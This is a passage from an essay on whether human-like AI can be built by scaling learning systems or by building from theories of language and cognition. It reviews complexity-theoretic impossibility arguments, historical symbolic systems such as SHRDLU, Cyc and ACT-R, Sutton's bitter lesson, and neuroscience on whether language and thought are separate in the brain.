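where B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so the program only has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n). Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with some probability δ(n). Both quantities can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

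This is a very low standard. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so a random guess is right 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the required margin over chance is 1/n², the program has to be right only 1.01% of the time. If no practical method can meet even this standard, none can produce a close imitation of a person.

### The proof

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a set of sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single binary digit. The task is to tell which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either an efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length does noticeably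 better than a coin toss.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that these possibilities are hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. They rely on Hirahara's proof, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a vast family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

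1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, so that there are only two possible behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on the samples and test the program it produces on new samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that no program beats chance.

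If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce an above-chance program in at least one of the runs. If no short program beats chance, M cannot produce one. The answer is therefore almost always right, and every step is fast, so M would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. No fast solution to that problem exists, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also think that building a mind piece by piece will fail. If engineers could quickly model each capacity and quickly join the pieces, they would have a quick way to model the whole.

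If the argument is sound, it rules out scaling insofar as scaling depends on imitating people. It also rules out an evolutionary search that selects programs for their resemblance to recorded human behaviour, because the theorem allows Dr Ingenia any search method. But a superintelligence wouldn't have to behave like a person, and the theorem does not cover training like AlphaZero's, which used no human games.

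### Which distribution the proof is about

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a more basic problem with the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Dr Ingenia, but in the reduction they let D be whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. A method that could learn human behaviour might fail completely on those other distributions, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

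Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most possible relations between positions and moves. If AI-by-Learning instead requires a method that works for every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion when applied to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" throughout the proof doesn't change its mathematics, but the proof then implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable, even though neural networks learned to do it in 2012.

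A defender could reply that human behaviour is almost as varied as an arbitrary distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. The records might then include the output of every possible program, and some of those outputs would be impossible to learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this reply works, because people have small working memories and so write down intermediate steps, which make the task easier for a learner that sees them. If the records omit those steps, the task may become impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, neither a learner nor a human observer could predict messages that a person had encrypted with a secret random key. The algorithms that people actually carry out may also be close to ones already published as computer code, which a learner could study.

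A successful proof would also have to account for inductive bias. No learning method is best for all possible problems, but a method can suit a particular problem extremely well. For example, convolutional networks look for the same small patterns all over an image, which seems to suit them to photographs. To show that no practical method suits human behaviour, a mathematician would first need a precise description of human behaviour. Nobody has one, and producing it would be a large part of the work that the understanding route requires. Anyone trying to prove that scaling cannot imitate people might therefore need much of the science that scaling is meant to avoid.

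Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI, though the theorem still holds as a claim about learning in general. The objection doesn't prove that machines can learn to think like people because, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, good inductive biases for AGI may not exist or may never be found.

Even a repaired proof would depend on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe this, but Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, argues that sceptics who believe the mind is physical should not take it for granted. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially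 unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept that something so unlikely happened.

Evolution's success doesn't show that the problem described by van Rooij and colleagues is easy, because evolution never had to imitate records of human behaviour. Intractability also concerns how the required computation grows with input size, and one success at one size is compatible with rapid growth. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* is too dismissive when it concludes that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI. It argues that complexity results mainly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, but exponential growth can make a problem infeasible even for an input of size 100. Still, a proof that the hardest cases need a huge amount of computation doesn't show how much the cases people care about will need.

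### Whether cognitive science faces the same barrier

Van Rooij and colleagues want to keep the science of cognition but give up on building minds. They think the theory of computation can help psychologists reject bad theories, such as one that requires the brain to solve an intractable problem in a fraction of a second. They also say that their theorem holds for any means of producing a human-like machine, not just machine learning. But the theorem is about finding a program from samples of behaviour, so it does not rule out building a machine from a complete explanation of the mind, if an engineer already had one.

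But scientists would first have to find the explanation, and Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, had already argued that this is intractable too. They imagine a scientist who has an error-free data set of situations and behaviours, and who looks for an explanation that is consistent with all the data and short enough to publish. They prove that no fast procedure can always find one, at least for some of the languages in which a scientist might write explanations. If there is no limit on length, there are languages for which no procedure, however slow, can always find one. With a limit, a scientist who happened to find a good explanation could quickly check that it fitted the data.

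If this result applied directly to real science, it would undermine the understanding route as badly as van Rooij's theorem would undermine scaling. But real psychologists study one kind of mind rather than every possible kind, and they can start from assumptions that happen to suit it. Rich and colleagues conclude only that there is no fixed, general procedure for producing good explanations. Physicists and chemists have explained a great deal without one. Similarly, engineers have no method that is guaranteed to learn every kind of behaviour, but they may still have one that learns human behaviour. It is hard to accept this defence for scientists and reject it for engineers.

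### Other claims of impossibility

Impossibility arguments differ in how much they would rule out, depending on the kind of limit they assert. Guerzhoy distinguishes tasks that no algorithm can perform, tasks that would take too long, tasks that a machine could perform but not learn from a feasible amount of data, and tasks that a particular kind of network cannot represent. Some critics also deny that human language is a computational process.

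Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, makes one of the stronger claims, that human mathematicians can do something no ordinary computer can. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can recognise the truth of such statements. If he is right, none of the three routes can fully reproduce human thought on ordinary computers. The usual reply is that Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent.

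To act sensibly, a mind has to work out which of its many beliefs matter in a new situation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that doing this perfectly is intractable in general, because it would take too long. McShane's example of the grandmother and her doctor involves the same difficulty. It would affect a program built from a theory as much as one that learned from data. But people don't solve the problem perfectly either, so a machine might also get by with shortcuts.

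Limits on one kind of network matter much less. An n-gram model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of earlier words, cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers. Critics who compare LLMs to n-gram models imply that LLMs have similar limits, but proving this would rule out only one design. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that LLMs lack the world models that human-level intelligence requires. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim about learning, because large enough networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Experiments would then have to determine whether training on text produces a world model.

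In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue that an LLM cannot reason perfectly, and they report experiments on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C." They argue that because "some A are C" also follows in traditional logic, the network has to divide its probability between "all" and "some" when it chooses the next word. This argument doesn't establish much, because the network could write one conclusion and then the other, or judge each correctly when asked about it separately.

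The experiments by Dong and colleagues are more informative. In one, they gave GPT-5 all 256 forms of syllogism. When they used long random strings in place of words, GPT-5 made the right decision every time, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. Dong and colleagues infer that more training cannot close the gap, because training stops once accuracy reaches 100%. But developers could also score the explanations, and training would then continue. In another experiment, a smaller network that takes syllogisms as input in the form of circle diagrams scored 99.8% on its original test. Its score fell to 56% on randomly generated diagrams, then rose to 97% after repeated training on its own mistakes. A model can clearly score well despite a poor grasp of logic, but neither experiment shows that it can't learn more. Dong and colleagues also report that a network with the geometry of spheres built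 into it can solve syllogisms without any training data. Even if they are right about learning from data, their work would support designing the structure of reasoning into a machine.

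## The record of systems built from theories of language and thought

Researchers have been writing programs based on theories of language and thought since the 1950s. Some started from grammar, others from common sense or the mechanisms of memory and decision. Meanwhile, other researchers worked on many of the same tasks using statistics, search and learning. The history of AI therefore allows a rough comparison of these methods, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

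### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about toy blocks, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) starts from the failure of early machine translation, which a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had announced in 1966. Winograd thought every translation project had failed because the computer had no knowledge of the subject being discussed. In one example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution." Someone translating this into French has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "they," and grammar doesn't determine which is correct.

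Nobody could give a program everything a person knows, so Winograd gave SHRDLU detailed knowledge of a tiny world. That world contained a simulated arm, a table, a box, and some blocks and pyramids, and the program had a vocabulary of about 200 words. One part of the program held a grammar of English, another worked out meanings, and a third stored facts about the scene and planned the arm's movements. Any part could call on the others partway through processing a sentence.

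Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, shows why this mattered with the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." Either a blue pyramid is standing on a block and should go into the box, or a block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU found the right reading in these steps:

1. The parser looked for the thing to be moved and proposed "the blue pyramid on the block."
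2. Before the parser went any further, the meaning programs checked this phrase. The word "the" implies a particular object, so they searched the stored facts for a blue pyramid standing on a block.
3. They found none, and the parser went back and tried "the blue pyramid" instead.
4. It then read "on the block in the box" as a single phrase giving the destination.
5. The planning part worked out the movements, the arm carried them out on the screen, and the program typed "OK."

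SHRDLU could also explain its actions. It stored the goals behind each movement, so a user could keep asking "why?" and get the next higher goal, until the program answered "Because you asked me to." A user could also define a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then tell SHRDLU to build one.

Even in its world of blocks, SHRDLU couldn't determine whether one pyramid can support another, because the scene contained no example and the program couldn't inspect its own stacking routines. Winograd later recalled that he had worked through the published dialogue line by line. The program would probably have answered questions close to those in the dialogue, but nobody tried to make it reliable enough for a stranger to use.

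Winograd thought a more basic problem was that SHRDLU had almost no model of the person it was talking to. If someone asks for the tool box and then says "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke," "it" means the table, because people don't repair bottles with tools. If the person had asked for furniture polish, "it" would mean the bottle. A listener works this out by considering what the speaker wants, and Winograd wrote that his rules covered only a tiny part of the knowledge this takes. In the 1980s he stopped believing that programs of this kind could understand language.

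### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to solve the problem of missing knowledge by writing it all down. He started Cyc in Austin, Texas, in 1984 to record what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it, such as that people stop buying things once they die. Cyc's staff write each piece of knowledge as a statement in a formal language based on logic. They group the statements into contexts, so that vampires can exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in that of ordinary life. An inference program combines statements to answer questions. General logical deduction was far too slow over so many statements, so the staff added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules.

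In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. He expected people to enter knowledge by hand for roughly ten years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 it held about 25 million statements, a hundred times his estimate, although many of them were simple facts rather than rules. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

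Cyc found customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn doctors' questions into searches of patient records. But Cyc's own reading never replaced most of the hand-coding. To read a sentence, a program has to choose among possible meanings, and that choice often requires the knowledge the program was supposed to get by reading. Cyc's owners published few results that outsiders could compare with other systems, so it is hard to say how much the last 20 million statements improved it.

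### Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, so they supply the fixed mechanisms and leave the knowledge to be added. Rosenbloom built Soar with John Laird and Allen Newell in the early 1980s. Soar keeps a description of the current situation in working memory and its long-term knowledge in rules of the form "if this holds, propose that." In each cycle, the matching rules propose actions and assign preferences among them, and Soar carries out the preferred one. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and works on it in the same way. It then stores the result as a new rule so that it doesn't have to solve the same problem again. Newell thought this mechanism might account for a great deal of human learning.

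Soar's best-known success was in military training. In a large exercise in 1997, Soar programs flew about 700 simulated missions for the US side over two days. They followed more than 5,000 rules, which programmers had written after interviewing pilots and which were useful only for flying.

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is more directly a theory of human psychology, with exact predictions about speed and error. Each fact in its memory has a strength B that depends on when the person used it before:

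B = ln(Σ tₖ^(−d)),

where tₖ is the time since the k-th use and d is normally 0.5. In the simplest case, the time needed to recall the fact is proportional to e^(−B). A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, gives a sum of 0.1, and after 400 seconds the sum is 0.05, so recall should take twice as long. Psychologists have tested predictions like this in hundreds of experiments, and have also matched the parts of ACT-R to activity in particular regions of the brain.

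Anderson's group used the theory to build a useful product, algebra software that compares a student's steps with an ACT-R model of how students solve such problems to choose hints and exercises. The RAND Corporation tested the software together with its course materials in about 150 American schools. It found no benefit in the first year, but in the second year the high-school course raised an average student's score by about eight percentile points.

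ACT-R, a theory of cognition, predicts human behaviour well but doesn't produce a general machine. Researchers write one set of rules to model subtraction and another to model driving. The architecture determines how fast the rules run and how memories fade, but it doesn't explain how a child acquires most of the rules.

### Language-endowed agents

McShane and Nirenburg's agents are the most thorough recent attempt to build language understanding from linguistic theory. Reuver describes five stages in which an agent identifies words and grammar, works out basic meanings, links expressions that refer to the same thing, uses wider knowledge to settle what is still unclear, and considers its situation. After each stage, the agent checks whether its interpretation is good enough to act on, and if so it stops processing.

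They built a training system for doctors in which the agents play patients. In a conversation that McShane prints, the doctor recommends an "EGD" and explains that it is a diagnostic procedure. The virtual patient doesn't know the term, so it adds the word to its lexicon and files the new concept under diagnostic procedures. Its store of concepts lists these as having risks and causing pain, so it asks about both. The doctor says that the procedure isn't risky and is only a little uncomfortable, and the patient records a risk of 0 and a pain of 0.1, then agrees. The agent uses the new word correctly straight away, and people can inspect every step.

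Learning from open text was much harder. McShane calls it the "Holy Grail of knowledge-based systems" and says the results were not yet good. Her team had specified more abilities than it had programmed, and programmed more than it had formally tested. For sentences that leave out a verb phrase ("we want to be in the kitchen, and now we can"), the program attempted only the cases it could handle. Skipping the others is sensible for an agent that can ask a person for help, but it makes a score hard to interpret.

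The 2021 book reports six tests of single abilities and two of the whole system except its final stage. According to Reuver, the book concluded overall that the agent produced "quite a number" of correct meanings. McShane and Nirenburg reject the field's standard tests because high scores on them don't guarantee a useful agent. Their objection is reasonable, but without a shared test nobody can tell whether their agents understood more than a rival system would have.

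### Speech, translation and Go

The earliest large contest between methods was in speech recognition. From 1971 to 1976 the US defence research agency ARPA paid several teams to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon compiled every sentence their system, Harpy, could accept into one network of about 15,000 states. Harpy searched this network for the path that best fitted the sound, and interpreted 95% of its test sentences correctly. HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, analysed sounds, grammar and meaning more elaborately, and interpreted 44% correctly.

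This was less of a defeat for expert knowledge than it seems, because linguistic experts had supplied the grammar and pronunciations in Harpy's network. HWIM's task was also harder, since its grammar allowed about 195 words at each point in a sentence, while Harpy's allowed about 33.

The clearer break came later, when Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM and others estimated the probabilities of sounds and word sequences from large amounts of recorded speech and text. Such statistical systems led the field by the late 1980s. Neural networks then took over more of the work. In 2011, Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network cut the share of wrong words on one set of recorded telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016, Microsoft's error rate on a similar test was 5.9%, about the same as that of professional transcribers.

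The first results in machine translation were mixed. IBM's Candide learned to translate French into English from the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament, and its designers put in very little grammar. In a US government evaluation in 1993, human judges gave it 0.58 out of 1 for fluency, against 0.54 for Systran, a commercial system that linguists had been improving for decades. Systran scored higher for conveying the meaning of the original, by 0.74 to 0.67.

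In a 2005 evaluation of translation from Arabic, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 and Systran's rule-based system 0.11 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with human translations. BLEU exaggerates this kind of gap. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that human judges could prefer Systran's French translations to those of a statistical system with a higher BLEU score. But statistical systems kept improving as they got more text. In 2016 Google replaced its statistical system with a neural network that made about 60% fewer errors on average, according to human judges.

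The computer scientist Hector Levesque turned sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen into a test, on the theory that a machine would need common sense to pass it. In a 2016 competition the best program got 58% right. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a neural network on about 40,000 similar problems, and it got 90% of the original kind right. They warned that networks can exploit associations between words in such tests, so the score doesn't prove that the network had common sense, but it shows that a machine could pass Levesque's test by learning, without anyone writing out common sense for it.

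Go is the cleanest comparison, because DeepMind removed the human examples from its own system and measured the result. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started with random moves and saw no human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, which produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

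(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full formula has another term, which discourages very large weights.) The network thus learns to predict both the winner and what the search would recommend. A better network makes the next search better, and the search then gives the network better targets.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A version trained for 40 days won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten the best human players. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules, the symmetries of the board and the search method, but no theory of how people play Go.

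### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin" over 70 years of AI research.

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Researchers usually plan as if the computation available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help at first.
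3. The gains then level off, because people can add only so much knowledge, and the added knowledge complicates the system.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
5. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, search and learning therefore win.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were dismayed when IBM's Deep Blue used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers find it satisfying to put their own understanding into a machine. He concludes that they should build in methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered.

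If Sutton's argument is right, it counts against the understanding route in practice, even if the case for that route is good in principle. A team could spend twenty years turning a theory of the mind into a program and be overtaken by a learning system before it finished. The argument is not an endorsement of LLMs, though, and Sutton has since criticised them for learning mainly from human-written text instead of from their own experience.

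### How the cases were chosen

Search and learning need some way to tell a better result from a worse one. Chess and Go have exact rules and an undisputed winner, and in speech recognition a researcher can count the wrong words. Much of what people do has no such clear measure. McShane quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who took part in the statistical turn of the 1990s and describes it as a deliberate move to simpler, more solvable tasks. He called these tasks low-hanging fruit and expected the next generation to run out of them. LLMs have since done well on many tasks that were hard in the 1990s, including open-ended conversation, so this objection has lost some of its force.

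Some of the cases are also mixed, because the systems relied partly on human knowledge. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, but it evaluated them using some 8,000 features that its engineers had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters. The 2020 version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a network whose design reflected a good deal of biology and geometry. DeepMind removed some of that built-in structure from the 2024 version, as Sutton would have predicted, but it had been part of the 2020 breakthrough.

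### Unequal spending

Another complaint is that knowledge-based methods received too little funding. McShane agrees with the computer scientist Yorick Wilks that these methods never failed a real test and "just got left behind." Work on them peaked in the mid-1980s, before modern computers and large collections of text were available. She therefore argues that comparing a statistical system of the 2010s with a knowledge-based one of the 1980s does not show which approach is better, and she wonders what knowledge-based work would have achieved with even a fraction of the later funding.

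Her complaint is strongest for the period after 2000, and unequal spending can explain much of the present gap. But it doesn't explain how statistical methods first took the lead. In the 1980s governments and companies spent heavily on expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and Japan ran a ten-year national programme to build computers for logical reasoning. Neural networks were unfashionable for much of that time. The IBM group behind Candide was small, and Systran had a head start of about twenty years. Statistical methods later attracted most of the money because they had begun to perform better.

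Cyc is also a partial answer to McShane's question. It had four decades of steady funding, and its staff could use every improvement in hardware and did the kind of work she says knowledge-based systems need. It still didn't take off. Cyc concentrated on general knowledge rather than language, so a defender of her agents could say it had the wrong theory.

### What the winning systems borrowed

Several basic parts of successful AI systems came from the study of minds. This makes the bitter lesson much weaker evidence against building superintelligence from an understanding of language and cognition than it would otherwise be.

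The artificial neuron goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician. They described a nerve cell as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt gave such units adjustable connections and showed that they could learn to classify simple patterns. Backpropagation, the method used to train today's deep networks, comes from calculus and doesn't seem to match what brain cells do, although the psychologist David Rumelhart was among those who made it popular in 1986.

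Convolution can be traced more clearly to research on the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex of cats responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others responded to the same edge anywhere in a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network he published in 1980, and Yann LeCun trained a similar one to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2012 a much larger convolutional network won the ImageNet competition with 15.3% of images wrong, while the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, got 26.2% wrong. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few notions about vision that modern networks keep.

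Speech recognisers have long used a pitch scale that psychologists derived in the 1930s by asking people which tones sounded evenly spaced, and many neural recognisers still do. In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, an idea every LLM depends on. But the detailed grammars that linguists spent most of their effort on had little influence on these systems.

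### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning is often cited as an idea that AI took from the brain. The history is more complicated. Psychologists had studied learning from reward since Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in the 1890s. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns in proportion to its surprise, meaning the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, and Andrew Barto extended this idea in 1981 to predictions that change from moment to moment. Sutton published the general method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. Its central quantity is the prediction error

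δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the reward the learner expects from the current situation onwards, r is the reward it receives on moving to the next situation s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner raises V(s) if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. It can therefore learn from each step without waiting for the final outcome. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s had already used a version of this, and the mathematics also draws on control engineering.

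The dopamine findings came later, in the early 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that received fruit juice after a signal. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the cells fired at the signal instead, and if the juice did not come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised the pattern of δ, and in 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the match in *Science*. Neuroscientists could interpret the recordings because the equation already existed.

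So the psychology of animal learning helped produce the algorithm, and the algorithm then helped explain the brain. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2020, when DeepMind and Harvard researchers reported that dopamine cells in mice seem to represent a range of possible rewards, as a newer family of learning programs does. This is a success for combining the sciences, but it doesn't follow the understanding route, in which the explanation comes before the machine.

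### Partial theories and a complete one

If the understanding route is sound but the sciences are still immature, programs built from partial theories would work in small domains, need constant help from their authors, and break down when a situation called for knowledge that nobody had written into them. They would look much the same if the route were hopeless, so their failures are weak evidence about what a complete theory could do. The failures are some evidence that a partial theory does not yield a proportionate part of a general mind. Yudkowsky's comparison with the organs of a body would lead one to expect this.

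Winograd, Lenat, Anderson and McShane all had precise ways to represent knowledge and reason with it, but none had an adequate account of how a mind acquires most of its knowledge or finds the relevant piece at the right moment. Adding more statements to Cyc didn't make up for this. A complete theory of cognition would have to include that account, and a machine built from the theory would probably learn most of what it knew. Sutton's argument would have little force against such a machine, because its builders would have given it a way to learn and let it acquire the knowledge itself.

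The evidence is firmer, though narrow, on whether a scientific understanding of language and cognition is necessary. Engineers built machines that recognise speech, translate and play Go without first explaining how people do these things, and in each case these machines came to outperform those that relied more heavily on human expertise.

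## What the sciences of language and thought can explain so far

Building superintelligence from scientific understanding would require explaining both language and thought. That task is smaller if people think in words, because a theory of language would then be a large part of a theory of thought. Most of the recent evidence from neuroscience suggests that language and thought are separate, at least in adults.

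### The language network

To find the parts of a person's brain that handle language, neuroscientists use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. The person reads sentences, then strings of nonsense such as "bizby acworrily midaral." The areas that respond more to the sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, make up that person's language network.

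*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research on the brain's language network. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. It responds most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to nonwords, so it seems to process word meanings as well as grammar. But it responds little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what someone else believes. Other networks handle those tasks. One responds to many kinds of difficult problems, including mathematics and code, and another responds when people think about other people's thoughts.

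A scan shows which brain areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. To find out, researchers study people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) used both methods on one task, judging who is doing what to whom. The pictures came in 40 pairs, such as a policeman arresting a criminal and the criminal arresting the policeman. People in the scanner judged whether each scene was plausible or, as a control, which way the picture was moving across the screen.

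In the 21 people whose scans were analysed, the language network responded more strongly to the plausibility task than to the control task, even though the pictures contained no words. The difference was greater when people judged sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues cite this study as one in which the network was largely silent, which understates its response to the pictures.

Ivanova and colleagues then gave the pictures to two men, S.A. and P.R., who had lost most of the language network in the left hemisphere many years earlier. Neither could name any of 60 pictures aloud, and both did no better than chance at understanding sentences such as "the man kills the lion." Yet S.A. judged 91% of the scenes correctly and P.R. 85%, while healthy people of about the same age averaged 96%. The men scored only 61% and 46% when judging whether a written sentence matched the same pictures. Healthy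 people scored 98%, and guessing would give 50%.

The cases of two men show that an adult can understand an event without working grammar. They don't show that language contributes nothing to thought, because both men could still match most single words to pictures and had used language for decades before they lost it.

Patients in larger studies tend to do worse. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) compared 37 people with aphasia and 23 without, all of whom had had strokes in the left hemisphere. One test was to arrange pictures to tell a story, which takes reasoning but no speech. People with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. On a test that required less reasoning, finding what was missing from a picture, the scores were 49% and 69%, a difference that was not statistically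 significant after adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, possibly through inner speech. But the injuries in the aphasic group were on average more than four times as large, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. Language areas also lie close to areas with other functions, so a large stroke can easily damage both. The two sets of results are compatible if language helps people solve many problems that they could also solve without it.

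It is harder to tell whether a mind could develop normally without language. Some deaf children spend years with almost no language because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some of these abilities develop late. Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman known as Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tests but badly on reasoning tests. Her case doesn't show how much of this was due to lacking words and how much to missing everything that people normally teach one another in words.

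Fluent language doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often speak almost normally despite an intellectual disability. So linguistics covers less of what the understanding route needs than one might hope. A complete theory of the language network would explain how the cook's assistant understood the words "Grab the fire extinguisher," but not how the assistant decided on a safe way to reach it.

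### Why separate brain networks do not limit what a machine can learn

In late 2025 Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, used this research to argue in *The Verge* that LLMs will never be intelligent. Landymore quotes the main steps of his argument in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*.

1. Human thinking is largely independent of human language.
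2. LLMs are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language."
3. There is therefore little reason to expect better models of language to match or surpass human intelligence, however many data centres companies build.

The conclusion also assumes that a machine trained on language can learn only what the language network does. Brain scans and aphasia studies don't support this assumption. They show which parts of the brain do which job, but an LLM learns from text, which people use their whole brains to write.

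Suppose a training document contains the words "347 plus 586 is 933." The person who wrote it did the sum outside the brain's language network, but the answer is still on the page. A model that has learned to add will predict such answers better than one that has only learned which words tend to go together, so training favours learning addition. Whether the model learns a general method or memorises a collection of cases depends on its architecture, the data and the training. Scanning people's brains can't show which it does. The premise is even less plausible for the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for solving a problem rather than for sounding like a person.

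Riley is right that fluency is poor evidence of thought, as people with fluent speech and impaired reasoning illustrate. Some knowledge, such as how to lift a heavy cylinder off a hook, also leaves little trace in writing. Tenenbaum starts from much the same facts about children and animals, but he concludes only that modelling the world is a better place to begin. Riley also predicts that AI will only ever recombine what people have already put into words. That prediction should be tested against what AI produces.

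### Language as a store of abstractions

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue the opposite, that language may be a key ingredient of general intelligence in both people and machines. They say that words are compact, which makes abstract ideas easier to hold in mind and reason about. They add that many generations have developed these words, so a child who learns a language acquires thousands of useful categories that hardly anyone could invent alone.

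Number words are a clear example of something that almost any child can learn but very few people could invent. Some deaf adults in Nicaragua who never learned a conventional language have trouble matching the exact size of a group of more than about three things, even though they handle money and live among people who count.

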